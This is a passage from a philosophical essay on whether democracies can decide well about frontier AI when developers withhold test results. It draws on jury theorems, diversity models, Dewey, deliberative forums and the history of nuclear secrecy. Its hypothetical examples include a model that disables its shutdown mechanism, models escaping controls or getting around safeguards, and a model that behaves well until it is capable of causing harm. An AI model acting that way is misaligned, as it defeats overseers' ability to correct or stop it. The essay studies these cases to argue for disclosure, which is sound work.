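In Dietrich and List's model, the facts influence the evidence, and the evidence influences the votes. Each juror has a better-than-even chance of reading the evidence as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to read it that way. But even an ideal observer would be wrong if the evidence were misleading, so the majority's chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

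For a group of any size, let *q* be the probability that the record supports the correct choice, and *m* the probability that a majority reads the record as an ideal observer would. The majority is then right with probability *qm* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *m*). The second term covers cases in which the majority is right by luck because it misreads a misleading record. With 101 voters who each read the record correctly with probability 0.55, *m* is about 0.844. If the record is misleading one time in five, the majority is right with probability 0.8 × 0.844 + 0.2 × 0.156, or about 71 percent.

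| Number of voters | Record never misleads | Misleads one time in twenty | Misleads one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 63% | 62% | 58% |
| 101 | 84% | 81% | 71% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 95% | 80% |
| 1,000,001 | Almost 100% | 95% | 80% |

A million voters with the worst record decide slightly less well than 101 voters with a record that misleads one time in twenty. Teaching the million to read their record more carefully would not help, because they already reach the ideal reading of it almost every time.

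Much of the public record on a frontier model is what its developer chose to publish. A newspaper, a university and a legislator's office may each write about the model's safety, but if they all rely on the same model card, they have only one source of evidence. Discussion does not solve this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people gain from deliberating largely because they share sources that others in the group lacked. People outside the company cannot share test results they have never seen.

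A developer's omissions are also likely to make its models look safer than they are. Suppose that half of all new models are dangerous, and that developers' reports make a dangerous model look safe 40 percent of the time but never make a safe one look dangerous. The record then misleads one time in five, as in the last column of the table. A very large electorate would never block a safe model, but it would let through 40 percent of the dangerous ones. Of the models it voted safe, about 29 percent would be dangerous.

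Even a unanimous vote would not lower that figure. Dietrich and List make the same point about criminal trials, where even a unanimous jury of ten million might be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Voters who suspected omissions could trust the record less, but they would not know from suspicion alone which models were dangerous.

New evidence from another source can raise the limit on how accurate a group's decision can be. If three testing programmes each gave the wrong answer one time in five, independently of one another, the answer given by at least two of them would be right about 90 percent of the time. This is Condorcet's theorem applied to tests instead of voters. But the testers need access to the model, and if they all have to test a version the developer picked, their errors may again have a common cause.

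Disclosure does not guarantee a correct decision. A developer might publish everything it knows and still be wrong because its tests missed a fault. The argument for disclosure is only that the public should be able to decide as well as the available evidence allows.

### Pooling different perspectives

Condorcet's voters choose between fixed options and need not talk to one another. Hong and Page's 2004 model is closer to a committee looking for a solution. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) describes the model and repeats the experiment. The possible solutions are 2,000 points arranged in a loop, each with a random score from 1 to 100. A problem solver is a search rule made of three different numbers. A solver with the rule 4, 12, 5 checks the point four steps ahead and moves there if it scores higher. It then does the same with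 twelve steps and with five, and keeps cycling through the three numbers until none of them leads to a better point. In a group, each solver starts where the last one got stuck.

Grim and colleagues compared nine randomly chosen solvers with the nine that had the best individual scores. Across 1,000 sets of random scores, the random groups averaged 94.82 and the best performers 92.53. The difference is small, but the random group scored higher 97.6 percent of the time. The best performers tended to use the same numbers, so they got stuck in the same places. Hong and Page summed up this kind of result as "diversity trumps ability", and the political theorist Hélène Landemore has used it to argue that large, inclusive groups can make better decisions than a few very able people.

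*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example of how a group can make progress that its members could not make alone. In a version adapted to AI, a committee can leave developers alone, ask them to test their models, require the tests, or require both the tests and an outside check of the shutdown mechanism. Each option is assumed to be better than the one before. An engineer can see how to improve on the first and third options, a lawyer only on the second, and an official only on the first. None of them could get from the first option to the last alone, but together they can, because the official proposes voluntary tests, the lawyer makes them compulsory, and the engineer adds the outside check.

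Now suppose the developer has hidden the trials in which its model disabled the shutdown mechanism. The outside check looks like a pointless expense, so the engineer does not propose it, and the committee unanimously chooses compulsory tests. The outcome is the same if the engineer knows about the trials but keeps quiet because of a confidentiality agreement, since neither of the others can improve on compulsory tests.

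The model thus needs two kinds of information, the different ideas that members bring and an accurate sense of how good each option is. Romaniega points out that Hong and Page assume the second, because all their problem solvers judge solutions by the same measure of value. Diversity does not by itself protect a group when that measure is wrong. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains that members of a diverse group explore more possibilities and are less likely to get stuck in the same place. If hiding a test result makes a dangerous policy look like the best option, this wider search makes the group more likely to find that policy.

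Critics also doubt that Hong and Page proved much about diversity. Hong and Page supported their simulation with a mathematical theorem, which Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), called incorrect as stated and trivial once corrected. The theorem assumes that every problem solver sometimes fails alone and, with Thompson's correction, that all of them together always succeed. It then compares a group containing every kind of solver with a group of copies of the single best one.

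Thompson, a mathematician, illustrates this with six solvers chosen by throwing a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly pick every solver at least once, and a group containing all six always finds the answer. Ten thousand throws will pick the best solver well over fifty times, so the "best fifty" are all copies of that solver and fail at the same points. An employer cannot hire fifty copies of one applicant, so the theorem offers no guidance on hiring. Thompson also reran the simulation with groups chosen to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure. These did worse than the typical random group, and she concluded that the benefit came from randomness.

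Defenders of the theorem have answered most of these criticisms. Kuehn, in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity, though he values her discussion of randomness. In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), Singer argues that diversity does explain the result and that Thompson's objection shows that diversity needs a clearer measure. Grim and colleagues agree that the theorem only needed a further condition about ties, and note that some diverse groups regularly beat random ones.

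Grim and colleagues also found an important limit to the result. When scores are completely random, a solver that does well on one problem has no advantage on the next, so the "best" solvers are mostly lucky. They then made the problems smoother by giving neighbouring points similar scores. Skill now carried over between problems, as real expertise does, and groups of experts typically beat the more diverse groups.

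Landemore's broad conclusion therefore needs more support than the theorem gives it. The case for disclosure does not depend on that conclusion. It requires only that some outsider, who may well be another expert, might notice something the company's staff have missed. Experts have to be able to see how good the options are even on the smoother problems, where they do best.

### Dewey's experiments

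Anderson prefers Dewey's account because it covers features of democracy that the others leave out or treat separately. Citizens discuss before they vote, they bring different experiences to the discussion, and they can use elections and protests to tell a government that a policy has failed. A law is in effect an experiment that the community adopts, observes and revises. In Anderson's case study, community forestry groups in South Asia learned less than they could have because they suppressed women's participation.

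The information here comes mostly after the decision, as people report how a policy has affected them. A firm can cut off this feedback without hiding anything from the original debate. Suppose a legislature decides to rely on voluntary safeguards for two years, and in that time a developer records thirty cases in which its models got around the safeguards. It fixes each one without disclosing it. When the legislature reviews its decision, the safeguards appear to have worked perfectly. Voters may then re-elect members for supporting a policy that was a mistake.

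To learn from an error, a community must also survive it and still be able to change course. A town that sets its parking charges too high can lower them next year. If the first serious failure of a frontier model killed a large part of the population, or left people unable to regain control of the system, nobody could use the lesson. A community therefore has to learn about such dangers from smaller events, before the failure it wants to prevent.

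Near misses are events that could have become disasters but did not. Suppose that each time a model escapes its controls, there is a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance of getting through fifty escapes without one is 0.99 to the fiftieth power, or about 60 percent. If the public heard only about catastrophes, it would probably have heard nothing after fifty escapes and might reasonably conclude that the technology was safe. Reports of the escapes would give it fifty cases to study, including what went wrong and what stopped each one from getting worse.

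The developer plays a larger part here than in the earlier models. People who suffer from a bad policy can complain about it, but a near miss usually leaves no victims, and often only the company knows about it. For example, a model that disables its shutdown mechanism in an internal test affects nobody outside the company. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in the summer of 2026 were unusual because they affected other companies, some of which could have noticed.

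Near-miss reports are easy to misread. A developer that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than a careless one, so a simple count would make the careful company look worse. Legislators therefore need to know how many trials a developer ran and how thoroughly it looked for incidents. Some dangers may also produce no near misses. If a model behaved well until it was capable enough to succeed in causing harm, there would be no earlier incidents to report, and the community would have to rely on the developer's forecasts and doubts.

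### Does legitimacy depend on good decisions?

Better decisions are only one reason people give for democracy. Ovadya and colleagues list two others, that democracy makes the use of power legitimate and that it distributes power in a way that reflects people's moral equality. Philosophers disagree about whether legitimacy depends on the quality of the decisions. Pure proceduralists hold that a fair procedure is enough to make a decision legitimate, even if the result is bad.

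David Estlund argues that fairness is not all that matters in collective decisions. If it were, a community could settle its disputes by tossing a coin, which gives everyone an equal chance. People prefer voting at least partly because they expect it to take account of reasons. On Estlund's view, which he calls epistemic proceduralism, a law is legitimate because the procedure that produced it tends to reach good decisions, and does so in a way that all reasonable citizens could accept. A mistaken law can therefore still be legitimate. This view does not commit him to rule by the most competent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he replies that nobody can identify the most competent people beyond reasonable doubt, so anyone excluded from power could rightly object.

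For Estlund, withheld knowledge matters because it makes the procedure less reliable. One hidden test result might do little harm to a legislature's general record, but regularly hiding bad results could do a lot. But his standard is fairly low, since the procedure only has to do better than chance. A legislature could still meet it if developers withheld some information. It would fall short on dangerous models if the available evidence made more than half of them look safe, because a large majority would then get those cases wrong more often than a coin flip would.

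Secrecy is harder to criticize under the simplest form of pure proceduralism. If a developer keeps all voters equally ignorant, they still have equal votes, and the procedure looks fair. A proceduralist can appeal to Bruno's ideal of equality to object when a company lobbies, since the company has an advantage over citizens who lack its knowledge. But that objection does not apply to a developer that keeps its knowledge secret and stays out of politics.

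Fabienne Peter defends a more demanding version in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*. She objects that accounts like Estlund's weigh correctness so heavily that they tend to treat lasting disagreement as a sign that someone is wrong. But people who keep disagreeing may be bringing out aspects of an issue that nobody yet understands well. Her standard is whether citizens can take part in this critical exchange on fair terms. A developer that hides a shutdown fault keeps them from doing so, even if nobody is harmed.

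Citizens then have a complaint that Estlund can explain only by citing the risk of worse decisions in other cases, but his view makes it easier to say which secrets matter most. The five steps draw on both views. A community's claim to know about risks does not depend on proof that disclosure would have changed the vote, but anyone applying step 4 has to judge how much the missing knowledge would have helped the community decide well.

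## The objection that the public cannot use technical knowledge

Disclosing technical knowledge can help a community decide well only if someone in the community can use it. Suppose the developer with the shutdown fault published the results of all 500 trials, including the four failures, along with its engineers' comments. Most voters would never hear of the document, and many who opened it would not understand it.

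This objection takes several forms. Some critics think voters have no reason to learn about technological risks, and others think voters fear the wrong dangers. Critics of disclosure laws say that hardly anyone reads what companies disclose, and some research suggests that skill with evidence can make people more partisan. These complaints need separate answers because any one of them could be right even if the rest were wrong.

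### Voters with no reason to learn

Walter Lippmann, a journalist who followed public affairs for a living, admitted in *The Phantom Public* (1925) that he could not keep up with everything democratic theory expected of a citizen. He doubted that better schooling would help, since new problems arise faster than teachers can explain them. He thought the public should leave the substance of most questions to the people directly involved and step in only occasionally, to back one side against another.

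In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan adds that it is sensible for a voter to stay ignorant. Suppose the better of two AI policies is worth $10,000 more to her than the other, and she has a one-in-a-million chance of casting the deciding vote. Even if studying the subject were certain to change her vote from wrong to right, it would be worth only one cent to her. Brennan thinks that many citizens who do follow politics are like sports fans, looking for reasons to cheer for their own side. He would consider giving more power to people who know more, which is close to guardianship.

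Brennan compares a bad electorate to a jury that convicts someone without considering the evidence. He argues that citizens can object to incompetent high-stakes decisions, just as the defendant can object to that verdict. But a jury can also reach a bad verdict because someone hid the evidence. By Brennan's own standard, people have a complaint against a developer that withholds what a legislature needs to decide competently. If his argument succeeds, it changes who should hear about the shutdown fault, but the well-informed minority he prefers would still need to.

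Lippmann also gave the public a task that depends on openness. He wanted people who cannot judge a dispute on its merits to ask which side is willing to submit its claims to inquiry, and to support that side. A voter doesn't need to know anything about machine learning to see that a developer won't let outsiders examine its tests.

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano gives voters a larger role. In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), he proposes a division of labour in which citizens choose their society's aims and the trade-offs among them, while legislators, officials and experts work out the means. A citizen who does not know how to test a model can still decide that she would accept slower medical progress in return for a lower risk of catastrophe. This division is democratic only if the experts pursue the aims that citizens chose. In later work, Christiano therefore relies on people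 whose knowledge overlaps, such as politicians who understand some of the science, to notice when experts fail to pursue those aims.

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a similar division for AI. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would spend three months learning about the technology and then choose three "constitutions", documents that set out the values a model should follow. Developers would have to adopt one of them to win certain federal contracts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, would evaluate how models trained under each constitution perform. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that citizens can set norms about safety and responsibility but are poorly placed to diagnose a technical incident, partly because the necessary details might be dangerous to share.

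Choosing aims can require knowledge of the means. How long people are willing to wait for a safer model depends on how much safer it would be, and the developer may have the only evidence on that. Frazier's council would learn from material compiled by experts in government and industry. If the industry experts left out the shutdown trials, the council could have sensible aims and still choose a constitution that served those aims badly.

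### Fear of the wrong dangers

Stephen Breyer, then a federal judge and later a Supreme Court justice, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that public alarm, badly drafted statutes and overcautious regulators reinforce one another, so that agencies spend heavily on small risks and neglect larger ones. One of his examples was a lawsuit over whether to spend a further $9.3 million cleaning up a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire that was already mostly clean. The extra work would have raised the number of days a year on which children could safely eat small amounts of the dirt from 70 to 245, but no children were eating dirt there because the site was a swamp. Breyer wanted a small, prestigious group of civil servants, partly insulated from politics, to set priorities across agencies.

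The legal scholar Cass Sunstein attributes part of the problem to what he calls probability neglect. When an outcome arouses strong feelings, people focus on how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. He cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, in which participants would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of an electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, they would pay $1 and $18. If people react to AI as they did to the shock, news that a model disabled its shutdown mechanism in four of 500 trials might frighten them almost as much as news that it did so in 400.

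Some apparent mistakes about risk are disagreements about values, as Shrader-Frechette argues in *Risk and Rationality*. An expert who measures risk only by expected deaths has decided that it does not matter whether the victims consented or whether they all die at once. In *Framework for Democratic AI Governance*, Ojanen, Björk and colleagues (2026) report the similar criticism that research treating AI regulation as a balance between acceptable risks and economic benefits makes regulation look apolitical and leaves little room for values.

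A survey from the late 1970s by the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein partly supports her. Members of the League of Women Voters and a group of students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. Yet the same laypeople estimated that nuclear power killed fewer people in an ordinary year than anything else on the list. They feared a disaster. Their fear rested partly on a value judgment about how much worse it is when many people die together, and partly on a factual belief about how large an accident could be, which better information might have changed.

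Breyer could call the New Hampshire clean-up wasteful because the parties largely agreed on how dangerous the soil was. Nobody has comparable measurements for frontier AI, and experts disagree about its gravest dangers, so it is harder to say which public fears are misplaced. Secrecy probably also worsens the problem Breyer describes, because people attend to what they can see, such as data centers. The civil servants Breyer proposes would also need the developers' test results to set better priorities.

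### Disclosures that nobody reads

Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandatory disclosure is a failed method of regulation because people receive far too many disclosures, cannot understand most of them, and often do not want to make the decisions the disclosures are meant to improve. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that simpler wording will help much.

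Evidence for this view comes from Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen, who tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement.

A warning that each buyer has to read to protect herself protects almost no one if only one in a thousand reads it. But in a country of 250 million adults, one in a thousand would be 250,000 people. A safety report read by even a small fraction of that number could affect a public decision, since the democratic case for disclosure does not require every voter to read the original.

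Most citizens would hear about such a report from others. An engineer at a rival company might notice that all four shutdown failures followed the same kind of instruction. A union whose members work alongside the model could ask their employer about it, and an opposition party could ask the government why it had done nothing. Journalists could cover the dispute for people who would never read the report. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz similarly argued in 1984 that Congress mostly waits for citizens and interest groups to raise the alarm about an agency instead of monitoring the agency itself. The press has also publicized the heaviest polluters in the Toxics Release Inventory.

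These intermediaries have their own interests. A rival whose model has the same fault may prefer to stay quiet, and an opposition party may exaggerate. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism is also still a useful warning about the form of disclosure. A developer could bury four failures in a 300-page document, or count failures differently from everyone else so that journalists could not compare its models with others.

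Citizens must also decide which intermediaries to believe. Anderson argues in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the internet can do this. They can check whether a speaker has relevant expertise, a conflict of interest or a record of deception, and whether the speaker answers critics or keeps repeating claims they have refuted. They can also find out whether most specialists agree.

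Anderson's main example was climate change, where many independent scientists had examined the evidence. But if only a developer's employees have seen its tests, every expert with first-hand knowledge has a conflict of interest, and there is no independent consensus to find. Laypeople who can tell which experts to distrust would still not know whom to believe.

### Knowledge that divides people

Anderson accepts that many people do not judge experts in this way. The explanation offered by Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology, is that people use their reasoning skills to defend the views of their political group, which would be more troubling than laziness.

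*Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, a 2013 working paper published in a journal in 2017, tested this on 1,111 American adults. Some participants saw results from an imaginary trial of a skin cream. Among patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream's users did worse, since 75 percent of them improved compared with 84 percent of the others, but the cream seems to work because 223 is the largest number. Other participants saw the same numbers as data on whether crime had risen or fallen in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers also switched the labels, so that the correct answer favoured the cream or the ban in some versions and not in others.

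People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem. On gun control, participants were more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics, and this gap was wider among the more numerate (about 45 percentage points, compared with 25 among the less numerate). If this is right, publishing detailed test results might mainly help the most capable people on each side argue for what they already believed.

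People do seem to be biased readers of political evidence, but later studies leave little reason to think that numerical skill makes the bias worse, as the original result suggested. Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman (2017) also found that people interpreted the gun control data more accurately when it confirmed their beliefs, but the effect was no stronger among more numerate people. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large random sample of Americans.

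Even if Kahan's result had held up, it would have been a poor argument for leaving decisions to the educated, since they showed the most bias. The link between education and division also varies by subject. Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff (2017) found that Americans with more education and scientific literacy were more divided on climate change and human evolution, but showed little such division on nanotechnology or genetically modified food. Facts about AI may therefore be more useful before people's views on it become tied to their party.

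Discussion may also affect people differently from reading a table alone. DemNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, claims in *New Paper* that growing evidence shows the assemblies reduce polarisation. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, think this measure misses an important difference. After a discussion, everyone may have moved in the same direction while the same people still agree with one another, or people may have found new allies.

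### Citizens with time and information

The critics mostly describe people who have little time and little reason to pay attention. Several countries have tried giving small groups of citizens the time and a reason. From 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, which parliament funded, ran consensus conferences on subjects such as gene technology and food irradiation. At each one, about fifteen laypeople spent two weekends learning about the subject. They wrote the questions, helped choose the experts, questioned them in public over several days, and wrote a report. After the first conference, on gene technology in industry and agriculture, the Danish parliament declined to fund work on genetically modified animals in its new biotechnology programme. The panel's report probably contributed, although its influence is hard to separate from that of a wider public debate.

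Three more recent forums, all held in November 2025, dealt with AI. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports on a deliberative poll about AI glasses. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of people answer a survey, discuss balanced information with one another and with experts, and then answer the survey again. The lab's *People Shaping AI* describes another poll, on AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) covers an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland.

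| Forum | Who took part | Who informed them | Who organised or paid for it | What changed or came out of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI glasses | 319 people in the US | Expert panels, and briefing papers that an advisory committee had vetted | Meta organised it with the Stanford lab | Opposition to glasses that decide for themselves what to record rose from 54.7 to 72.7 percent |
| AI agents | 503 people in the US and India | Expert panels, and briefing papers that academics and non-profit groups had vetted | The Stanford lab, with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft | Participants were open to riskier medical and financial uses if there were safeguards, such as the user's final approval |
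| AI in general | 40 people in Switzerland, from 177 volunteers | A professor from the organising centre, two members of parliament and the association CH++ | EPFL AI Center and the University of Geneva, with money from the centre and Stiftung Mercator Schweiz | 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, and a more favourable view of AI |

The people who discussed AI glasses learned some things much better than others. The share who could correctly describe frontier AI rose from 51.2 to 78.7 percent, but the share who could say what kind of data language models use barely changed, from 12.0 to 13.4 percent. Their views on policy still became firmer. Support for having no rules on the use of AI glasses in public fell from 35.8 to 24.3 percent, and the share with no opinion fell from 8.3 to 0.4 percent. The lab surveyed a control group before and after the event but published only a comparison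 of the earlier answers, so it is unclear how much of this change the event caused.

These figures fit Christiano's division of labour fairly well, because people revised their views about what they wanted from a technology without learning much about how it works. They also give the sceptics some support, because nothing here suggests that the participants could have judged for themselves whether a shutdown test was well designed.

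These organisers also did not ask them to judge anything of the kind. Meta, which sells AI glasses, held a forum about who should control the glasses. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), the guiding questions for the forum on agents were how people should use agents and where users see the most value. Both questions assume that companies will release agents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a forum with a more political subject. In October 2025 the lab asked 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss Colorado's AI law, including developers' legal responsibilities.

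The Swiss organisers had an interest in the outcome too. The assembly asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL, its host university, among the examples. Participants trusted the EPFL team, rating its neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but the briefing could still have been unbalanced. In a survey before the assembly, 63 percent of 734 respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The assembly called for limits on AI's power to make decisions autonomously, but it did not choose loss of control as one of its five main issues.

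Company forums also have little power. Ovadya and colleagues rank democratic processes by how much authority they have. At the lowest level above unilateral decisions, an organisation chooses the question and interprets the answer as it likes. At higher levels, the organisation must normally carry out the decision, then loses the power to veto it, and eventually the process starts automatically, for instance before a new model's release. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, complains that companies have done too little with their experiments. She advised an OpenAI programme that in 2023 funded ten teams to develop ways of consulting the public, and she says it never came close to what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

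Participants in both the Swiss assembly and the glasses forum left with a better opinion of AI. In the glasses forum, the share who thought AI had positive effects on their lives rose from 38.2 to 47.2 percent. Their opinions may have improved because they learned more about a useful technology, or because of what their hosts chose to tell them. A committee that vets briefing papers for balance can ask for a missing argument, but it cannot notice that a test result is missing if no outsider has seen it. Careful deliberation therefore does not protect citizens from a developer's secrecy, and they may trust an incomplete account more because they worked hard to understand it.

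### Who should receive the details

A critic could accept this and still argue that developers should confidentially inform one expert government agency instead of the public, which would avoid panic and unread reports. But Christiano's account requires people outside the agency who understand enough to notice its mistakes, and Anderson's requires independent experts whose agreement or disagreement laypeople can observe. Neither is possible if developers give the evidence only to that agency.

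Developers should therefore give the technical results to several bodies that do not answer to one another, such as a regulator, outside researchers and the advisers of both governing and opposition parties. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, so only some of them should get details that would help an attacker. The public needs a short account that uses the same measures for every developer, and it needs to know where experts disagree.

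Citizens' panels should write their own questions, as the Danish panels did, and should be able to ask a developer whether it has relevant results that the briefing papers omit. An independent expert with access to the developer's records could check the answer without showing the panel anything dangerous.

Panels are too slow to help in an emergency. The Swiss assembly met over two weekends a fortnight apart, but officials will have to act within hours if a model has just escaped its developer's control. Citizens can judge the response only afterwards, and only if the developer and the officials disclose what they knew at the time.

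## Secret nuclear decisions and rule by experts

Citizens could not judge many early decisions about nuclear weapons even years later, because their governments kept the evidence secret. Robert Dahl thought this was a problem for democracy in general. In *Atomic Energy and the Democratic Process* (1953), his introduction to a collection of essays on the subject, he wrote that secrecy had given a few people control over decisions affecting more lives than any old-fashioned authoritarian ruler had probably ever affected (passages reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb*, 2016). He added that even without secrecy, atomic energy seemed to present choices that most people could not understand or control. He allowed that this might be a temporary adjustment in a healthy democracy, but suspected that such cases were becoming more common.

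When the facts about a technical subject are secret, the public cannot learn enough about it to judge whether the secrecy is justified. If only experts can understand a decision and only they are allowed to see the evidence, they rule as guardians in practice, even if the constitution gives them no such power.

Dahl developed this point in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985) by distinguishing delegating authority from alienating it. A community that delegates a decision can set the terms and take the decision back. But according to passages in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear weapons are not only a threat to our survival but democracy*, Dahl feared that most citizens knew too little to understand the terms on which they could safely delegate. In that case, they had lost control and lived under what he called "a de facto regime of guardianship", even though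 elections continued.

### Dahl's case against guardians

Plato's guardians need to know what is good for the community, know how to achieve it, and be willing to pursue it. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture given in Chile and based on the book, Dahl (1985) tested the idea of rule by guardians on nuclear weapons because he thought no other subject suited it better.

Dahl began with moral knowledge, using questions that American Catholic bishops had raised in a 1983 pastoral letter. Is it permissible to threaten a nuclear war that it would be wrong to fight? Which targets may a country aim at? Dahl also asked when surrender would be better than fighting on, a question he thought fear and taboo had kept people from discussing. People cannot answer these questions with physics or military training, and Dahl suspected that working with the weapons every day might even dull their moral sense.

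He also doubted that the experts' practical judgment was as good as it looked. Specialists are laypeople outside their own field, and many technical recommendations depend on untested assumptions about how the world works. In the 1970s the United States put several independently aimed warheads on each missile. Critics predicted, largely from common sense, that the Soviet Union would do the same, and it did. By the time of the lecture, the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides return to single warheads. As late as 1982, the American centre responsible for warning of a missile attack had no reliable emergency power supply.

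Such mistakes show that experts are fallible, but not that ordinary citizens would make fewer. Dahl's argument about risk is stronger because it would apply even to experts who made no mistakes. He imagined two strategies. The first would probably prevent nuclear war indefinitely, but if war came, almost every American would die. The second was more likely to end in war, but the war would kill only about a quarter of the population. If the chance of war is 10 percent under the first strategy and 40 percent under the second, expected deaths are about a tenth of the population under each (0.1 × 1 = 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1). Anyone who cares most about avoiding war will choose the first strategy, and anyone who cares most about the country's survival will choose the second. More expertise could improve the probability estimates, but it could not settle which of these people is right.

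Guardians must also want what is good for everyone else. Dahl doubted that people with unchecked power would keep wanting it, and he noted that subordinates tend to distort what they tell such rulers. Nobody had found a satisfactory way to select guardians or to remove the bad ones. He concluded that experts should work under the authority of others rather than govern.

In *The democracy and substantive justice*, Shaveko objects that governing takes virtues and competence that some people inevitably have more of than others, and so questions whether universal suffrage is morally justified. Dahl could accept that governing takes qualities people have unequally and still reply, much as Estlund does, that nobody can reliably identify the most competent.

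Dahl's remedy was a group of well-informed ordinary citizens. The best-known version appears in his 1989 book, *Democracy and its critics*, where he returned to the subject of guardianship. About a thousand people, chosen at random from the whole electorate, would study one issue for perhaps a year and then announce what they thought should be done. Specialists would advise them, and they could hold hearings and commission research. Dahl called this body a "minipopulus" and wanted it to supplement the legislature. Its verdict would represent what the public would think if it had time to study the issue.

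Foreign Policy In Focus calls Dahl's ideas for citizen participation "so much tweaking" and favors abolishing the weapons instead. The minipopulus also has a more immediate problem. It gives citizens time to understand a hard subject but no access to classified facts, so it addresses only one of the two problems Dahl identified in 1953. Without security clearances, its thousand members would spend a year studying only what the guardians had chosen to release, and with clearances they could not fully explain their verdict to everyone else.

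### Three decisions

On 8 January 1947 six British ministers, meeting as a secret committee called GEN 163, decided that Britain would build an atomic bomb. The prime minister, Clement Attlee, had left out two senior colleagues who had objected to the cost of the atomic programme, and he did not tell the full cabinet. Parliament heard about it sixteen months later, on 12 May 1948, when the defence minister, A. V. Alexander, told a backbencher who had asked a question that atomic weapons were among those under development. He refused to say more, saying it would not be in the public interest.

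British voters then went through two general elections, in 1950 and 1951, knowing little more than that. When Winston Churchill returned to office after the second, he was surprised to find that Attlee's government had spent nearly £100 million on the project without Parliament realising it. Ministers had hidden first the existence of the policy and then its cost, neither of which had much to do with how to build a bomb.

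The American decision on the hydrogen bomb was less secret, mostly by accident. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to start a crash programme to build a far more powerful weapon. The advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, reported on 30 October. They thought the weapon had a better than even chance of working within five years, but all eight members present opposed the programme, largely on moral grounds. Edward Teller and other scientists pressed for it, as did Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. A few members of Congress therefore took part, but the public was not supposed to know about the debate.

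On 1 November another senator, Edwin Johnson, mentioned the weapon on television while arguing that scientists could not keep secrets, and newspapers took up the story. On 31 January 1950 President Truman announced that work would go ahead. Voters therefore knew about the choice before he made it, but not the arguments. The advisers' report stayed secret until the 1970s.

The report proposed a better arrangement, in which the government would declassify enough for a public statement on the scale of destruction the bomb would cause, but not how to set it off. The experts who wrote it had full access to the secrets, and they thought the public could know what the weapon would do without learning how to make one.

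The United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. It exploded with about two and a half times the expected force, and radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. On 11 March the Atomic Energy Commission announced that 236 islanders and 28 Americans had been exposed to some radiation, had no burns and were reported to be well. The public learned that the fallout had made people ill when the boat's 23 crew members reached port with radiation sickness on 14 March, and one of them died in September.

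The Commission did not publish its main findings on fallout until 15 February 1955. It then said that the ash had contaminated about 7,000 square miles so heavily that people there might have needed to leave or take shelter to survive. In the meantime, American civil defence officials had been planning to evacuate cities in a nuclear war. The merits of that plan depended heavily on fallout, since people on an open road would have had little protection from it.

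This secrecy had some purpose. The physicist Joseph Rotblat used Japanese analyses of the ash to work out that the bomb got much of its energy from a casing of ordinary uranium, which was a secret of its design. But a warning about fallout required a map of the contaminated area, and the Commission could have published that without a chemical analysis.

### Which conflicts with democracy are inherent

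The literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons have given American presidents a king's power over life and death. A population can refuse to continue a conventional war, because such a war needs soldiers, factory workers and public support, but a nuclear war needs only a few people and may be over within hours. Scarry holds that the US Constitution does not permit presidents to have this power, because it gives Congress the power to declare war.

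More disclosure would not satisfy Scarry, because citizens who knew everything about the launch procedure would still have no say in whether to launch. Her argument implies that access to information is not enough for self-government.

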